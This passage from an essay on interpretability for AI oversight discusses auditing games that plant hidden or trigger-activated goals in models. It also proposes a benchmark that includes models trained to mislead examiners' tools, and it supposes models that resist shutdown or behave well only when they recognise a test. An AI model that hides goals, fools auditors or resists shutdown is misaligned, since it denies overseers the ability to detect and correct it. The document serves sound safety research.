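Researchers can turn some questions about intent into testable ones. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions overseers would like to answer, such as whether a model has an objective it would deny having. He proposes training a separate AI system on many experiments with the model under study. This system would turn each question into a measurable criterion, then produce data that meets it.

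Suppose researchers conclude from a model's activations that it aims to keep itself running. They can test this by staging new situations in which the model is told to shut down and seeing whether it resists. But they can't safely stage the most important situation, in which the model really could take control, and a model that recognises a test may behave well throughout.

### The cost of reading instead of acting

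Even if people could safely extract knowledge from AI systems, organisations might not wait for them to do so. Hubinger asks of every safety proposal whether a leading developer could train a system that way without losing its lead, and whether the system would do the jobs people want done. Olah thought in 2019 that microscopes probably could not compete with agents, so he put more hope in using interpretability to inspect models before release.

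The grandmaster study gives a rough idea of the loss. The players chose AlphaZero's move 25% of the time before they studied its lines and 47% afterwards. Letting AlphaZero choose would have scored 100% by definition, so study closed

(47 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 29%

of the gap, even if the whole gain was real. It also took hours of work by some of the world's best players. In mathematics, computers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, while Aaronson expects people to need years to extract its ideas.

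Speed matters less where people already act slowly. A drug takes years to test, so spending a month working out why a model recommends it would add little delay. Hubinger also suggests that a group with a strong lead and very good tools could rely on microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents. This depends on the lead lasting. A company selling software agents would gain little from studying a model slowly while its competitors' agents did the work.

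AI systems could describe a model's features for people, as GPT-5 agents did for all 16,384 of Biohub's protein features. This would be much faster, but people would then have to trust the AI's descriptions. In protein research they can check some of the descriptions against databases, but no such database exists for a model's goals.

### Planted knowledge and planted goals

Where there is no answer key, researchers can create one by altering a model and asking others to find the change. Olah's team was doing this in 2019 in what it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters an image classifier so that, for example, it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing the classifier's mistakes.

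Versions of the game now exist for language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given written descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents without them, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including some that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

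Tests with planted behaviours are the closest thing to the evidence that chess and biology lack, because someone knows the right answer. But they are easier than examining an ordinary model. A behaviour planted by brief fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a goal that forms gradually. Shone and Dunlap's comparison also requires a clean copy of the model, which doesn't exist if the goal formed during the main training. Examiners will keep looking if they expect to find a planted behaviour, but with an ordinary model they don't know whether there is anything to find.

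A harder version of the game would mix several kinds of model and not tell the examiners which was which:

| Model | What the results would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing planted | How often examiners report goals that aren't there |
| Goal added by fine-tuning, clean copy available | How well current methods work in the easiest case |
| Goal mixed into the main training data, no clean copy | Whether examiners can manage without a comparison |
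| Goal planted, then training to mislead the examiners' tools | Whether the tools work on a model that hides its goal |

The examiners would have to state each goal and predict what the model would do in situations they had not seen. Others would then run the model in those situations and count the correct predictions. Comparing the examiners' results with those of a separate group that could only question the model and read its answers would show how much access to the internals had helped.

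The audit would have to be large. Even if examiners found the goal in all 30 models, the true rate of misses could still be nearly 10%, because a method that misses one goal in ten would find all 30 about 4% of the time. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 models with no misses. Using small models would make this affordable, but the result might not hold for larger ones.

Latent knowledge needs a different test. The quirky models made errors on questions whose answers the researchers knew, so the researchers could label any number of examples. For a closer match to the camera problem, organisers could invent a factory with its own machines and faults, and train a general language model on its sensor records. Anyone reading the records in the ordinary way would miss some of the faults, but knowing about them would help the model predict later readings. The organisers would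 know about every fault but give the examiners labels only for the obvious ones.

The organisers would first have to check that the model's predictions reflected the hidden faults, since otherwise there would be nothing to extract. Examiners would then try to extract this knowledge by questioning the model, training probes on the obvious faults, and reading written descriptions of the model's activations. The main measure would be their accuracy on faults that had fooled people. A method that worked as well on those as on the obvious faults would have extracted knowledge that its users lacked and could not have labelled.

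A planted goal may still differ from one that forms by itself. Researchers could partly test this by planting goals with several methods, letting examiners develop their tools on some methods, and scoring the tools only on the others. A tool that works on only one method is probably detecting the method rather than the goal. The rest of the evidence would have to come from unaltered models. Examiners could study a model's internals and publish dated predictions of misbehaviour before anyone observed it.
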